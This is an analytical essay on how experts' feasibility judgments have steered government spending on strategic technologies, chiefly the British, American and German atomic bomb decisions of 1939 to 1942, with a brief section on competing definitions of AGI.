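# How scientific judgments of feasibility have steered state investment in strategic technologies

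## What is a feasibility judgment, and how can we tell whether it moved a government?

Governments often have to decide whether to pay for a technology before anyone has shown that it works. Officials rarely know enough to decide alone, so they ask scientists and engineers, or scientists and engineers come to them. An expert or a committee then gives a feasibility judgment, which is a statement on whether people can make the technology work, by when and at what cost. Such judgments matter most for strategic technologies, which a state believes could change its military or economic standing against its rivals. The atomic bomb is the standard example, and others include long-range rockets, fusion power, codebreaking machines and artificial intelligence (AI).

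States will pay for preliminary studies on thin evidence because studies are cheap. The harder step is commitment, when a state moves from paying for studies to paying for a full attempt. Experts' verdicts have sometimes settled that step, but states also commit because they are at war, because a rival seems to be ahead, or because an agency wants a bigger programme. In those cases, a government may have a scientist's report on file that did not affect the decision.

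### Four claims that share one word

Someone who calls a technology feasible may be making any of four claims:

- It is physically possible. No law of nature forbids it.
- Engineers can build it, with materials and skills that exist or that somebody can develop.
- It can be ready in time, which may mean before a war ends or before a rival has one.
- It is worth its cost, compared with what the same money and people would achieve elsewhere.

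Suppose a country at war asks a chemist about a new aircraft fuel. The chemist has shown in the laboratory that the fuel holds twice the energy of petrol, and tells the air ministry that bombers burning it could fly far deeper into enemy territory within two years. The energy figure is correct, but the fuel corrodes every pump the engineers try, and they need nine years to find an alloy that resists it. The war ends in the fourth of those years. The ministry needed to know when the fuel would be ready, and the chemist got that wrong. An engineer who said the fuel could never work would also have been wrong, but would have given the ministry better advice, because the fuel could not have been used in the war.

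A problem that is judged impossible can also come to be seen as merely difficult. Inertial navigation guides a vehicle with sealed instruments that sense its motion. These instruments cannot tell the pull of gravity from the vehicle's own acceleration, so it seemed they could never establish which way was down. Engineers got round this by having the system calculate how the direction of "down" turns as the vehicle travels over the curved Earth. MIT OpenCourseWare's study questions on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's history of missile guidance include how this "problem of the vertical" went from a physical impossibility to a "technical difficulty". The objection was sound physics, but it ruled out only one way of building the device.

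Timing depends on money, whereas physical possibility does not. "Ten years" usually means ten years at some level of spending, so halving the budget changes the forecast. A costed estimate, which is a feasibility judgment that gives quantities, time and money, is therefore much more useful to a government than a general opinion that something "may work one day". A minister can accept or refuse a plan to produce a given tonnage of material over a given number of years.

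Whether a weapon is worth its cost is only partly a scientific question. An expert can estimate the cost, but how much a country should give up for the weapon depends on values, and scientists have their own. Petersen (2008), in *The practice of climate simulation and its social and political context*, describes Roger Pielke's four roles for scientists who deal with policymakers. The pure scientist seeks the truth and ignores its practical uses, and the science arbiter answers only questions that science can settle. The issue advocate uses expert standing to promote a particular interest. The honest broker explains the uncertainties and values behind the different policy options. Petersen observes that advocates in the climate debate often argue over how uncertain the simulations are, instead of being open about the values that divide them. Scientists can easily do the same with weapons.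 A physicist who thinks a bomb would be monstrous may tell the government that it would be impractical, giving a feasibility judgment that rests on a moral objection.

### Who gives the judgment

Some feasibility judgments come from a scientist who writes to a minister uninvited. Others come from members of a permanent committee, who will have to deal with the same officials again the next year. Officials can also commission a panel to answer one question. They choose the panel's members and the wording of the question, and can often guess the answer. A programme's staff also report on their own work. They have seen the failed tests, but their salaries depend on the programme continuing.

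Position therefore affects both what people know and what they stand to gain. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that confidence in a technology does not simply rise with knowledge of it. MacKenzie proposed that the people who build a technology and produce the data on it have many doubts, because they know how much guesswork went into each figure. Its users doubt it least, because they are committed to the programme and rely on results they did not produce. Doubt rises again among outsiders who distrust the institution or back a competing technology. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the laboratory, the certainty trough is the dip in the middle. Officials who hold budgets are often in this middle group. The sociologist Harry Collins has a simpler rule for science in general, "distance lends enchantment", which is recorded in Physics Today's *Questions and answers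 with Harry Collins*.

British regulators of xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people, seem to have been in this position in the 1990s. Brown's *Hope Against Hype* (2003) draws on interviews with members of the body that oversaw the field. One recalled that success had seemed "just around the corner" once researchers had dealt with hyperacute rejection, the immediate immune attack on a foreign organ. Another said that the regulators had not realised how long it would take, and blamed a prominent scientist for raising expectations. Those expectations mattered because the promised benefit to patients justified severe experiments on primates. These are recollections, and the second regulator admitted to speaking with hindsight. The mistake they describe is still one of timing, since surgeons in Maryland did put a gene-edited pig's heart into a living patient in 2022.

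Builders do not always pass on their doubts, either. Brown points out that scientists who carefully qualify their findings in a journal will drop the qualifications in a press release about the same work. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. They complained that hype could harm their research, but many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funds. Another motive is influence, which the infectious-disease modellers interviewed for *Wrong, but Useful* worried about losing. One described the "hard trick" of persuading a policymaker to rely on a model while explaining that the model is wrong, and another feared that officials would ignore good advice if it came with all its uncertainties attached.

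Another problem with the trough is its assumption that builders are the best judges of their own work. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found that they were sometimes worse than some users at spotting the shortcomings of their models. She also found it hard to separate builders from users, since several groups contributed to each model. Outsiders vary too. *Does "distance lend enchantment"?* summarises survey research in which better-informed members of the public are more positive about some technologies and more critical of others. Officials therefore cannot use the trough to decide whom to believe, but it is a good reason to check how close a speaker was to the technology and whether that person sounded as confident in private as in public.

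### Testing whether the judgment moved the money

A large budget that follows a confident report doesn't show that the report caused it, since the same scare may have produced both. The report affected the budget only if the state would have spent differently without it, and nobody can observe what the state would have done. The best substitute is to ask the same five questions about every case.

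1. What did the experts judge? They may have addressed physical possibility, engineering, timing or worth, with figures or without.
2. What did the money do before and after? If spending was already climbing when the report arrived, the report did not start the climb.
3. What reason did officials record? Minutes and letters from before the decision count for more than speeches and memoirs from after it, because a minister who wants to cancel a programme will gladly quote a critical report.
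4. What did other countries do with the same science? If physicists everywhere had read the same papers and only one state built the machine, the published science cannot be the whole explanation.
5. Does a rival explanation fit as well or better? The usual candidates are a military threat, a change in the budget, a complementary invention and the interest of some institution in having the programme.

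A complementary invention makes another technology practical or worth having, as the alloy would for the fuel in the example. If the ministry had turned the chemist away and then funded the fuel as soon as the alloy appeared, the metallurgists would deserve the credit for changing its mind. Institutional interest would be the better explanation if the air force had already wanted to build long-range bombers and used the fuel to justify them.

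Threat is harder to separate from expert opinion, because fear of a rival often rests on a judgment of how far the rival has got, or could get, with the same technology. That is also a feasibility judgment, usually made with much worse evidence. When fear of a rival led a state to spend, it matters whether the fear came from scientists' reasoning about what the rival could build, or whether the state would have funded any weapon on offer.

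Comparing countries is probably the most informative of the five checks, but it is crude. Countries with access to the same science differ in wealth and in the danger they face, and their advisers may have drawn opposite conclusions from the same papers.

The answers lead to one of four grades of effect.

| Grade | What the record has to show | How it would look in the fuel example |
|---|---|---|
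| Decisive | Without the judgment the state would have chosen differently, or years later | The ministry has refused to pay. It sees the chemist's figures, records them as its reason and funds a plant, with no new threat or spare money to explain the change |
| Contributory | The judgment altered the size, timing or direction of spending, but other causes did much of the work | The enemy has just fielded a longer-range bomber. The ministry would have paid for some answer to it, and the chemist's figures steer the money to this one |
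| Used as justification for a choice already made | Officials had settled the matter first and cited the judgment afterwards | The ministry has signed the contracts and then asks the chemist for a supporting letter |
| No visible effect | Spending kept to its course and no record connects it to the judgment | The ministry files the chemist's letter and its budget stays as it was |

The grades apply to pessimistic judgments as well as optimistic ones. A pessimistic report that kept a state from spending anything can be decisive, although this is harder to establish because a decision not to act leaves fewer papers behind. The hardest grades to tell apart will be "contributory" and "used as justification", because the difference depends on when officials made up their minds, which they do not always record. "No visible effect" means that the surviving records show no influence, but the judgment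 may still have influenced officials through a conversation that nobody recorded.

### The predictions people remember

People who want to discredit a sceptic still cite the physicist Lord Kelvin, who declared in 1896, seven years before the Wright brothers flew, that he had no faith in any kind of flight except ballooning. Hardly anyone quotes the engineers who correctly doubted the nuclear-powered aircraft, on which the United States spent about a billion dollars between 1946 and 1961 without ever flying a plane on reactor power.

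Famous examples of expert pessimism are a biased sample. When experts wrongly say that a machine can never be built, the story is memorable because the machine now exists, but a correct "never" leaves nothing to point to. Anyone who learns about expert pessimism from these examples will conclude that it is nearly always mistaken. People also tend to forget failed optimism. Brown argues that promoters of a new field almost have to exaggerate to attract money and allies, and that when the promise fails, they tend to move on to newer fields that have not yet disappointed anyone.

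Funding distorts the record further. A state that believes the optimists pays for an attempt, which shows whether they were right. Pessimistic judgments often go untested because the state that accepts them funds nothing, so nobody can say how many workable technologies governments have turned down this way.

Well-known cases can therefore show how a judgment affects a budget, or fails to, but not how often experts are right or how often governments listen. Leaving out the cases in which experts gave a judgment and nothing changed would bias the selection further, because only cases of influence would remain.

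### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Judging whether either is feasible is difficult in a way that judging the atomic bomb was not, because researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI, while everyone can agree on whether a bomb has exploded. This is one of several reasons to be careful when comparing AI with the bomb.

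In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They adapt psychologists' tests for people and combine the results into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) compares each system with a sample of people on ten mental faculties, such as reasoning and attention. A system above the median on all ten does at least as well as half of the sample on each faculty, and a much stronger one would reach the 99th percentile on all ten.

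The choice of standard can reverse the judgment. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts how Bubeck and colleagues saw "sparks" of AGI in the language model GPT-4 because it could solve unfamiliar problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Even the later systems that researchers tested in 2025 fell short of the well-educated-adult standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) attributes this to their "jagged" profile, with very strong results on knowledge but poor ones on some basic abilities, notably storing long-term memories. The standard requires parity across the whole range. The same paper notes that the definition leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough.

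A machine that fails such a test could still matter a great deal to a government. One with a poor long-term memory might still break ciphers or design weapons, and so be a strategic technology without being AGI. A forecast of "AGI within ten years" is a claim about timing, and nobody can check it until the forecaster has said which test the machine must pass. No human benchmark is high enough to identify superintelligence. The most demanding test that *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* mentions requires a system to equal the best score in the human sample on every faculty, and a superintelligent system would by definition far exceed that.

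## Which judgments led Britain and the United States to fund the atomic bomb?

Between 1939 and 1941, some physicists thought an atomic bomb was hopelessly impractical, while others told the British government that one could be ready in about two years. They mostly agreed on the laws of physics but disagreed about how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and how much the uranium-235 would cost to produce.

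### Why the amount of uranium-235 mattered

A neutron is an uncharged particle found in the nuclei of atoms. When one strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split in two and release energy. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered this process, called fission, in December 1938. Each fission releases new neutrons, 2.3 on average by the measurements available in 1940. If more than one of them splits another nucleus, the number of fissions grows at every step, producing the chain reaction that a bomb needs.

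Ordinary uranium does not explode, because 99.3% of it is uranium-238, which absorbs most neutrons without splitting. Only 0.7% is uranium-235, a lighter form, or isotope, that splits easily. The two are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in weight. One method, gaseous diffusion, pumps a uranium gas through a long series of fine barriers, which the lighter molecules cross a little faster.

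A small piece of pure uranium-235 does not explode because it has a lot of surface for its volume, so too many neutrons escape to sustain a chain reaction. The critical mass is the amount at which fission produces just enough neutrons to replace those that escape. A simple bomb fires together two pieces that are each below the critical mass but exceed it when joined.

The explosive in one bomb therefore costs roughly M × c, where M is the number of kilograms of uranium-235 it contains and c is the cost of separating one kilogram. In 1939 physicists could only guess at both numbers, and multiplying them compounded the errors.

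### The first doubts

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr said in 1939 that nobody could separate the uranium isotopes without turning the United States into "one huge factory". *Crucial?* (Lee, 2022), a history of Britain's part in the project, takes a similar remark from a 1962 book by the physicist Edward Teller, so the exact wording is uncertain. Bohr's remark concerned engineering and cost, not whether a chain reaction was physically possible.

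Henry Tizard, who chaired the British government's committee on the science of air defence, was also doubtful. According to Lee, who cites Ronald Clark's biography of Tizard, he told the War Cabinet that there was a very low probability of "anything of real military significance". Popular accounts say he put the odds at 100,000 to 1 against, but Lee gives no odds, and Lee's version is safer to repeat.

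In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate that the critical mass of ordinary uranium was 44 tons, or 13 tons if a surrounding shell reflected escaping neutrons back. Ord mistakenly describes these as masses of uranium-235. Nobody had yet calculated the critical mass of the pure isotope, although Lee writes that scientists assumed it would also be measured in tons.

### Einstein's letter and the slow committee

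In the United States, refugee physicists pressed the government to act. Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner consulted Albert Einstein in July 1939. That autumn Alexander Sachs, an adviser to President Franklin Roosevelt, presented their case to the president, along with a supporting letter from Einstein. Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, director of the Bureau of Standards.

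According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official 1945 account by the physicist Henry Smyth, the committee told Roosevelt on 1 November 1939 that atomic power and an atomic bomb were both possible. It recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for measurements, and the Army and Navy supplied $6,000. In April 1940 the members discussed a report that a large section of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had turned to uranium research, but they made no definite recommendation because they were waiting for a measurement of how well carbon would work in a reactor. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in all, compared with several million dollars for the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which worked on radar.

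That comparison matters because the government was willing to spend on military research before it was at war. In his letter, Einstein warned officials but did not estimate what a bomb would cost or when one might be ready. The letter helped start American studies of the bomb, but it had no visible effect on the decision two years later to go beyond them.

### From tons to kilograms

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, worked out how a chain reaction would proceed in a lump of nearly pure uranium-235. Most earlier work had concerned slow neutrons, which split uranium-235 more readily. *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* showed that slow neutrons could never make a good bomb. Each step of the reaction would take about a ten-thousandth of a second, so slow that the heat would blow the uranium apart with little more force than an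 ordinary explosive. Fast neutrons in pure uranium-235 would take a few billionths of a second per step, fast enough to release much of the energy before the metal expanded.

Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 by assuming that a fast neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres on average before hitting a nucleus. They calculated a critical radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams, and they suggested 1 kilogram as a suitable size for a bomb.

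Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was far too low because they assumed that a nucleus was about three times as likely to catch a neutron as it really is. The critical radius is therefore about three times larger than they calculated. Since mass grows with the cube of the radius, the critical mass is about 30 times larger, according to a note added to the memorandum in 1994. The corrected figure is around 18 kilograms.

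The correction would have mattered much less than the discovery did. Frisch and Peierls imagined a separation plant of about 100,000 tubes that would produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. The time such a plant would need for one bomb depends entirely on M:

| Uranium-235 in the bomb | Time to produce it at 100 grams a day |
|---|---|
| 1 kg (the bomb they proposed) | 10 days |
| 18 kg (their critical mass, corrected) | 6 months |
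| 13 tons (Perrin's lower figure, if it had all been uranium-235) | about 350 years |

A government could shorten a six-month production time by building a bigger plant. If a bomb had required tons of material, Bohr's description of a huge factory would have been fair.

Frisch and Peierls were less sure of the cost, which they admitted they lacked the experience to estimate reliably. They wrote only that it was "certainly not prohibitive". They also chose to separate the isotopes by thermal diffusion, which uses a difference in temperature, and American engineers later found that this method could not enrich uranium all the way to weapons grade. But Frisch and Peierls named the critical size as their main uncertainty and explained that it could be settled by separating a small amount of uranium and measuring it.

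Frisch and Peierls warned that the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use, but they did not let this moral doubt affect their estimate of whether it would work. They argued for starting at once because Germany might also be able to build one. They had no evidence of a German bomb project, but German physicists could read the same published data, and they thought the only effective answer to a German bomb would be the threat of a British one.

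As enemy aliens, the two men had little access to politicians. They gave the memorandum to their department head, Mark Oliphant, who sent it to Tizard. A committee code-named MAUD, led by the physicist George Thomson, began examining the question in April 1940.

### The MAUD report

In July 1941, after fifteen months of work, the MAUD Committee (1941) judged that a uranium bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive in the war. Its members wrote that they had begun "with more skepticism than belief". Their report told the government how much uranium and what plant the project would need, what it would cost and when a bomb could be ready, and named the industrial firms that had advised on these estimates.

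The figures for output and yield in Ord's summary differ from those in the first part of the committee's report by factors of about three and two respectively, possibly because Ord drew on the more technical second part. The table compares both sets of figures with Ord's figures for the American uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, and converts currency at four dollars to the pound.

| | MAUD report, first part | Ord's summary of MAUD | What happened |
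|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 per bomb | 25 lb (about 11 kg) | 10 kg | About 51 kg (64 kg of uranium at 80% purity) |
| Yield, in tons of TNT | 1,800 | 3,600 | About 13,000 |
| Cost of plant | £5 million ($20 million) | $20 million | At least $870 million |
| Output | 1 kg a day, or 3 bombs a month | 10 bombs a year | 1 bomb every two months |
| Running cost per bomb | About $0.4 million (worked out below) | $1.4 million | About $97 million |
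| First bomb | Material ready by the end of 1943 | – | August 1945 |

According to the encyclopedia article *Tube Alloys*, the committee expected its plant to cost £1.5 million a year to run and to use £2 million of uranium and other materials, a total of $14 million a year. Ord's figure of $1.4 million per bomb is correct if the plant makes ten bombs a year. At three bombs a month, the figure is about $0.4 million, so the real cost was some 250 times the estimate, rather than the 70 times Ord gives.

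Most of that error lay in c. One bomb every two months implies that the American plants produced about 0.8 kilograms of uranium-235 a day, close to the rate MAUD had planned for. But the plants cost more than forty times as much to build as MAUD had estimated, and each kilogram cost about fifty times as much to produce. M was too low by a factor of four to five, partly because the Americans used more than twice the critical mass for their design. The committee's physicists had done fairly well on the physics, including the yield per kilogram, which they predicted would be about 160 tons of TNT and which turned out to be 250. They did much worse at estimating the cost of an industrial process that nobody had yet run on a large scale.

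The MAUD Committee's forecast of when a bomb could be ready was more accurate than it looks. The committee allowed about 29 months from July 1941 and warned that any delay in starting would delay the bomb by the same amount. The Americans did not start work at full scale until September 1942, and they dropped the bomb 35 months later. They kept roughly to the committee's timetable by spending far more than it had thought necessary.

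Britain acted on the report within weeks. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, sent the prime minister a minute recommending development of the bomb. A copy of the minute survives in The National Archives' *Tube Alloys Project* folder. On 30 August 1941 Churchill wrote that he was "quite content with the existing explosives" but should not stand in the path of improvement. In Lee's account, he thus became the first national leader to approve an atomic weapons programme.

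### Three American reviews and a visitor

Meanwhile, American officials were getting advice that gave them little reason to hurry. In the spring of 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's military research, asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the uranium work. Arthur Compton, a physicist at the University of Chicago, led the panel. On 17 May the panel predicted radioactive material to drop on an enemy by 1943, a reactor for ships in three or four years, and a bomb at an uncertain date, no earlier than 1945. It had considered a bomb only in connection with slow neutrons, more than a year after Frisch and Peierls had shown that these would not work. A second report, on 11 July, covered the engineering and identified no immediate applications. Both reports disappointed Bush, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official American history, because he wanted to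 know whether uranium would be useful in a war that might come soon. The first report still helped to secure $267,000, which officials approved on 18 July.

Within days of the second report, Bush and his close colleague, the chemist James Conant, received a draft of the MAUD report from their liaison office in London. *The Manhattan Project* treats this as the turning point in the American effort. In the draft, scientists whom Bush, Conant and Roosevelt all respected set out specific plans for a bomb.

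A better-known story gives the credit to Oliphant. He flew to the United States in August 1941, officially to discuss radar, and asked Briggs why the Americans had hardly responded to MAUD. In a recollection quoted by Ptak (2008), Oliphant found that Briggs "had put the reports in his safe" without showing them to the Uranium Committee. Oliphant told the committee about the British work himself, and in late September he went to Berkeley to persuade Ernest Lawrence, one of the most influential physicists in the country. Szilard later joked that Congress should create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first one.

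Oliphant's visit probably sped the decision up by some weeks or months. It certainly helped to rouse Lawrence and others, who pressed Bush to move faster. Ord presents the visit as the step that led to major commitment, but the copies in Briggs's safe were not the only ones, and Bush had been reading the British conclusions since July. Smyth's official American account mentions Oliphant only as the stimulus for one of several informal discussions, although it gives the British little space in general.

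Bush asked Compton for a third review, this time with specific questions about critical mass and destructive power, partly to check MAUD's results. In its report of 6 November 1941, the National Academy of Sciences (1941) panel estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. It expected bombs in significant numbers "within three or four years" if the country made every possible effort. It estimated that the separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million and the rest of the work about $30 million. The amount of uranium-235 in the actual bomb fell within the panel's range, and the bomb came three years and nine months after the report. The plant estimate was at least nine times too low, but much closer than MAUD's.

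The British and American reports were not fully independent, although Smyth calls them independent evaluations because the Academy panel never received the British review. The panel's appendices use a secret British calculation of the bomb's efficiency and British data on bomb damage, and the panel explains why it disagrees with a conclusion it had heard from the British physicist G. I. Taylor. The reports' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, though the Americans had also made their own calculations of the critical size.

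### Bush goes to the president

Without waiting for the third review, Bush met Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace on 9 October 1941. He summarised the British findings and discussed what a bomb would cost and how long it would take, stressing how uncertain all of this was. Roosevelt said he could find the money and, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, told Bush to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research and development. Bush could explore construction needs with the Army, but needed the president's further approval before starting production.

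Roosevelt had agreed to a much larger effort to find out whether a full attempt at a bomb made sense, but he had not yet committed to paying for that attempt. He based his decision on the more optimistic British report. The Academy's report, the most careful of them, reached him only in late November. Bush told him that its estimates were more conservative than the British ones. They added support for a course the two men had largely settled.

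Roosevelt returned the Academy report with a short note of approval on 19 January 1942, after Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor had brought the United States into the war. In September 1942, General Leslie Groves took command of the project, and it received the highest priority for supplies.

Ord divides the spending at that point. The United States spent about $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the last three, more than a hundred times as much. Smyth counted only about $300,000 of approved projects by November 1941, so most of the $15 million must have come in the following ten months. Spending therefore rose sharply twice, first after Bush's meeting with Roosevelt and the reorganisation that followed, and then far more steeply once the Army took over.

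### Would the war have brought the money anyway?

There is a good case that the United States would have built the atomic bomb without British help. Lawrence expected the country to enter the war eventually, and by the summer of 1941 the British had indications that Roosevelt did too. The United States committed billions only after Pearl Harbor, when money for weapons was plentiful and officials feared that Germany was ahead. According to the Department of Energy history, by the spring of 1942 the project had gone from "too little money and no deadlines" to plenty of money and too little time. Lee concludes that the United States would have built the bomb before Germany with or without British help.

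The war does not explain when funding first rose, however. Britain had been fighting since September 1939, and the Americans had known about the Berlin research since the spring of 1940, but for two years uranium received a small fraction of what radar did. Bush went to the president after reading a British report that gave reason to expect a bomb in time, which two Academy reports had not done. Officials announced the reorganised programme to the Uranium Section shortly before Pearl Harbor. Other countries at war had access to much of the same physics and did not build a bomb, so being at war was not enough.

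Scientific progress, as well as the MAUD report, pushed the Americans forward. By September 1941, new measurements of uranium-235 and growing confidence in isotope separation had led Compton and Lawrence to ask for another review. Without the British report, the Academy panel might have reached similar conclusions some months later, when the United States was already at war. Lee doubts that the bomb would have been ready by August 1945 without British participation, and a delay of even a few months would have meant finishing it after the date when Japan surrendered.

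MAUD's judgment therefore contributed to the American decision to fund the bomb. It led the United States to expand its programme sooner and direct it towards a bomb, though most of the money was made available because of the war. Some such judgment was still necessary, since it is hard to see Roosevelt spending $1.8 billion on a weapon that his own advisers could not promise in time for use in the war.

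In Britain the judgment was decisive in winning Churchill's approval. The country was already at war when Tizard expressed his doubts, and the main change between then and Churchill's minute was the estimate of how much uranium a bomb required. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 had altered the military position, but nothing connects it to the decision on uranium. Churchill was content with existing explosives, so he was hardly looking for a reason to build new ones. In the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*, Peter Hennessy similarly writes that the memorandum and the MAUD report together "triggered the British quest for a bomb". But the effort Churchill approved fell short of a full attempt, because Britain never built a full-scale separation plant during the war.

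### Why such a poor cost estimate did little harm

MAUD's estimate for a separation plant was $20 million, but the American bill came to $870 million. The American decision survived this error partly because the government funded the work in stages, each of which gave it a better idea of the price before it paid for the next. The MAUD Committee had advised that no really large spending would be necessary until engineers had tested a 20-stage model of the plant. The Academy panel asked for "some millions of dollars" for trials before anyone spent more, and Roosevelt reserved the decision on production.

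The United States also paid for several methods at once rather than relying on MAUD's choice. The British committee had favoured gaseous diffusion and dismissed the alternatives, including the electromagnetic process and plutonium, an artificial element that can also fuel a bomb. Gaseous diffusion and the electromagnetic process each took about a quarter of the whole budget. The plutonium route cost about a third as much as the uranium route and produced more bombs.

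Above all, the United States could afford the project even at forty times the estimated cost. Spending peaked at about 0.4% of national income in 1944, and the entire project cost as much as nine days of the American war effort. If the critical mass had been in the tons, no plausible budget would have produced a bomb before the war ended.

MAUD's claim that uranium would do its damage more cheaply than ordinary explosives proved less accurate. An appendix to the third Academy review put the cost of dropping 4,000 tons of TNT at about $50 million, including the aircraft and crews that would be lost. At that rate, matching a 13,000-ton atomic blast with TNT would have cost roughly $160 million. The separation plants had made enough material for three uranium bombs by the end of 1945, so their cost came to nearly $390 million per bomb. The American government, however, had come to care far more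 about having the weapon before the war ended than about its price per ton of explosive.

At American prices, the British plant estimated at £5 million would have cost more than £200 million. Britain had no margin for such an error, because it was already short of industrial capacity and within range of German bombers. An accurate estimate might well have led Churchill to reject the project. By the middle of 1942 John Anderson, the minister in charge, had concluded that the British project would have to merge with the American one, and warned that British knowledge was losing its bargaining value every month.

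## Why did Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union not commit to a bomb during the war?

Physicists in Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had read the same papers on fission as their British and American colleagues. All three governments paid for some work on uranium during the war, but none paid for a full attempt at a bomb. German officials heard that a bomb was possible, but not when it could be ready or what it would cost. A Japanese naval committee concluded that nobody could finish one before the war ended. The Soviet Union had stolen British and American results, but in 1943 it had only about fifty people on the project.

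### What German officials heard

The German army took an early interest. In April 1939 Paul Harteck, a chemist in Hamburg, told the Army Ordnance Office, which developed the army's weapons, in a letter that fission might yield a powerful explosive. By September Ordnance had taken charge of a loose network of scientists known as the Uranium Club. The club's leading theorist, the Nobel laureate Werner Heisenberg, reported in December that a reactor was feasible and that almost pure uranium-235 would make an explosive thousands of times more powerful than any in existence.

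In July 1940 Heisenberg's colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker pointed out an easier route to a bomb. A working reactor would turn some of its uranium into a new element, later called plutonium, that would also explode and that chemists could separate from the uranium. *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (Walker 2005), which draws on institute records that Soviet forces took from Berlin in 1945, describes a patent application in which Weizsäcker proposed using the new element in a bomb.

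The Germans therefore knew in principle about both routes to a bomb by the summer of 1941. They saw little reason to hurry, because Germany had beaten France and seemed to be winning the war. That changed when the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled. In December 1941 Ordnance had to concentrate on projects that would yield results soon. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) takes this to mean within nine months. Ordnance called in the directors of the uranium institutes and asked them, for the first time, when the new weapons would be ready and whether they could help decide the war.

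Heisenberg had written a progress report the week before, but he discussed only a reactor and did not mention explosives. He wanted 5 to 10 tons of uranium metal and the same amount of heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. He warned that Germany could not produce heavy water on a large scale in 1942 without many more workers.

German Army Ordnance completed a full review of its nuclear project in February 1942. It estimated that a bomb would need about 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive. But making the explosive was the last of three tasks it planned to begin once a reactor was running, and it said that nobody could yet reliably assess the prospects. Ordnance decided that nuclear weapons would not win the war for either side and handed the project to the Reich Research Council, a civilian body.

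### Heisenberg and Speer

The transfer put the scientists at risk of being sent to the front. When the army called up Harteck and Weizsäcker, Heisenberg and another colleague had to use their military contacts to get the orders reversed. The group now needed to convince powerful people that its work was important. In a talk to political and industrial leaders that February, Heisenberg described uranium-235 and plutonium as explosives, in Walker's translation, "of utterly unimaginable effect".

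On 4 June 1942 Heisenberg spoke to Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and was more guarded. He said it did not seem impossible that a working reactor would one day lead to explosives. He also warned that some of the best American laboratories were working on the problem, and that if the war with America lasted several more years, nuclear energy might suddenly decide it.

Heisenberg had good reason to be cautious. The scientists were exempt from military service only as long as the project seemed valuable, but they would have to answer for any promise they failed to keep. Abraham Esau, the physicist who ran the project before and after Ordnance did, reportedly told them not to talk too much about a bomb unless they wanted to spend the next two years behind barbed wire. Scientists in that position are likely to be vague about dates when they judge feasibility, whatever they privately believe.

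Ordnance had reached its own conclusion months before the June meeting, although the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* treats that meeting as decisive, saying that Germany gave up the idea because Heisenberg was sceptical. Speer decided that no bomb would be ready during the war, but according to Walker's book *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) he also chose to support the research generously. In his memoirs, Speer recalled offering to build cyclotrons at least as large as the American ones. These particle accelerators were then the only practical means of making traces of plutonium to study. Heisenberg declined, saying that Germany lacked the experience. If Speer remembered this correctly, he was willing to spend more than the physicists would ask for.

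### Did the Germans try?

Walker and his critics disagree about how to describe this record. Walker holds that the scientists were neither incompetent nor secretly resisting Hitler. In his view, they did good work that looks modest only beside the Manhattan Project, and officials made a reasonable decision not to expand it. He argues that whether the Germans "tried" to build a bomb depends on what the word means. The state never made the industrial effort required, but the scientists worked as hard as their materials and resources allowed. In 2005, however, he wrote that Heisenberg and Weizsäcker had not used every means available to give the Nazis nuclear weapons.

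Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, reply that Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than starting one and failing. They attribute this mainly to the lack of a German equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. Heisenberg gave the explosive half a page in a 42-page report on reactors, and described something closer to a runaway reactor than a bomb. The technical chapter of the February 1942 review, which drew on about 140 secret reports, covered the splitting of uranium-235 by slow neutrons but not by fast ones, on which a bomb depends. The review cited no research report on plutonium, although Weizsäcker had drawn attention to it a year and a half earlier. Officials never asked the physicists to work out how a bomb would function, and no physicist volunteered to do so.

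The estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms fits this account badly. It is close to the 2 to 100 kilograms that the American Academy panel had given three months earlier. Walker takes it as proof that somebody in Germany calculated the critical mass at least once, although he has not found the calculation. But Heisenberg had great trouble working out the critical mass when he heard about Hiroshima. He was then a prisoner at Farm Hall, an English country house where British intelligence was secretly recording him. Popp and de Klerk conclude that he had never done the calculation before. Both inferences could be correct if somebody else calculated the estimate. It may also have been a guess.

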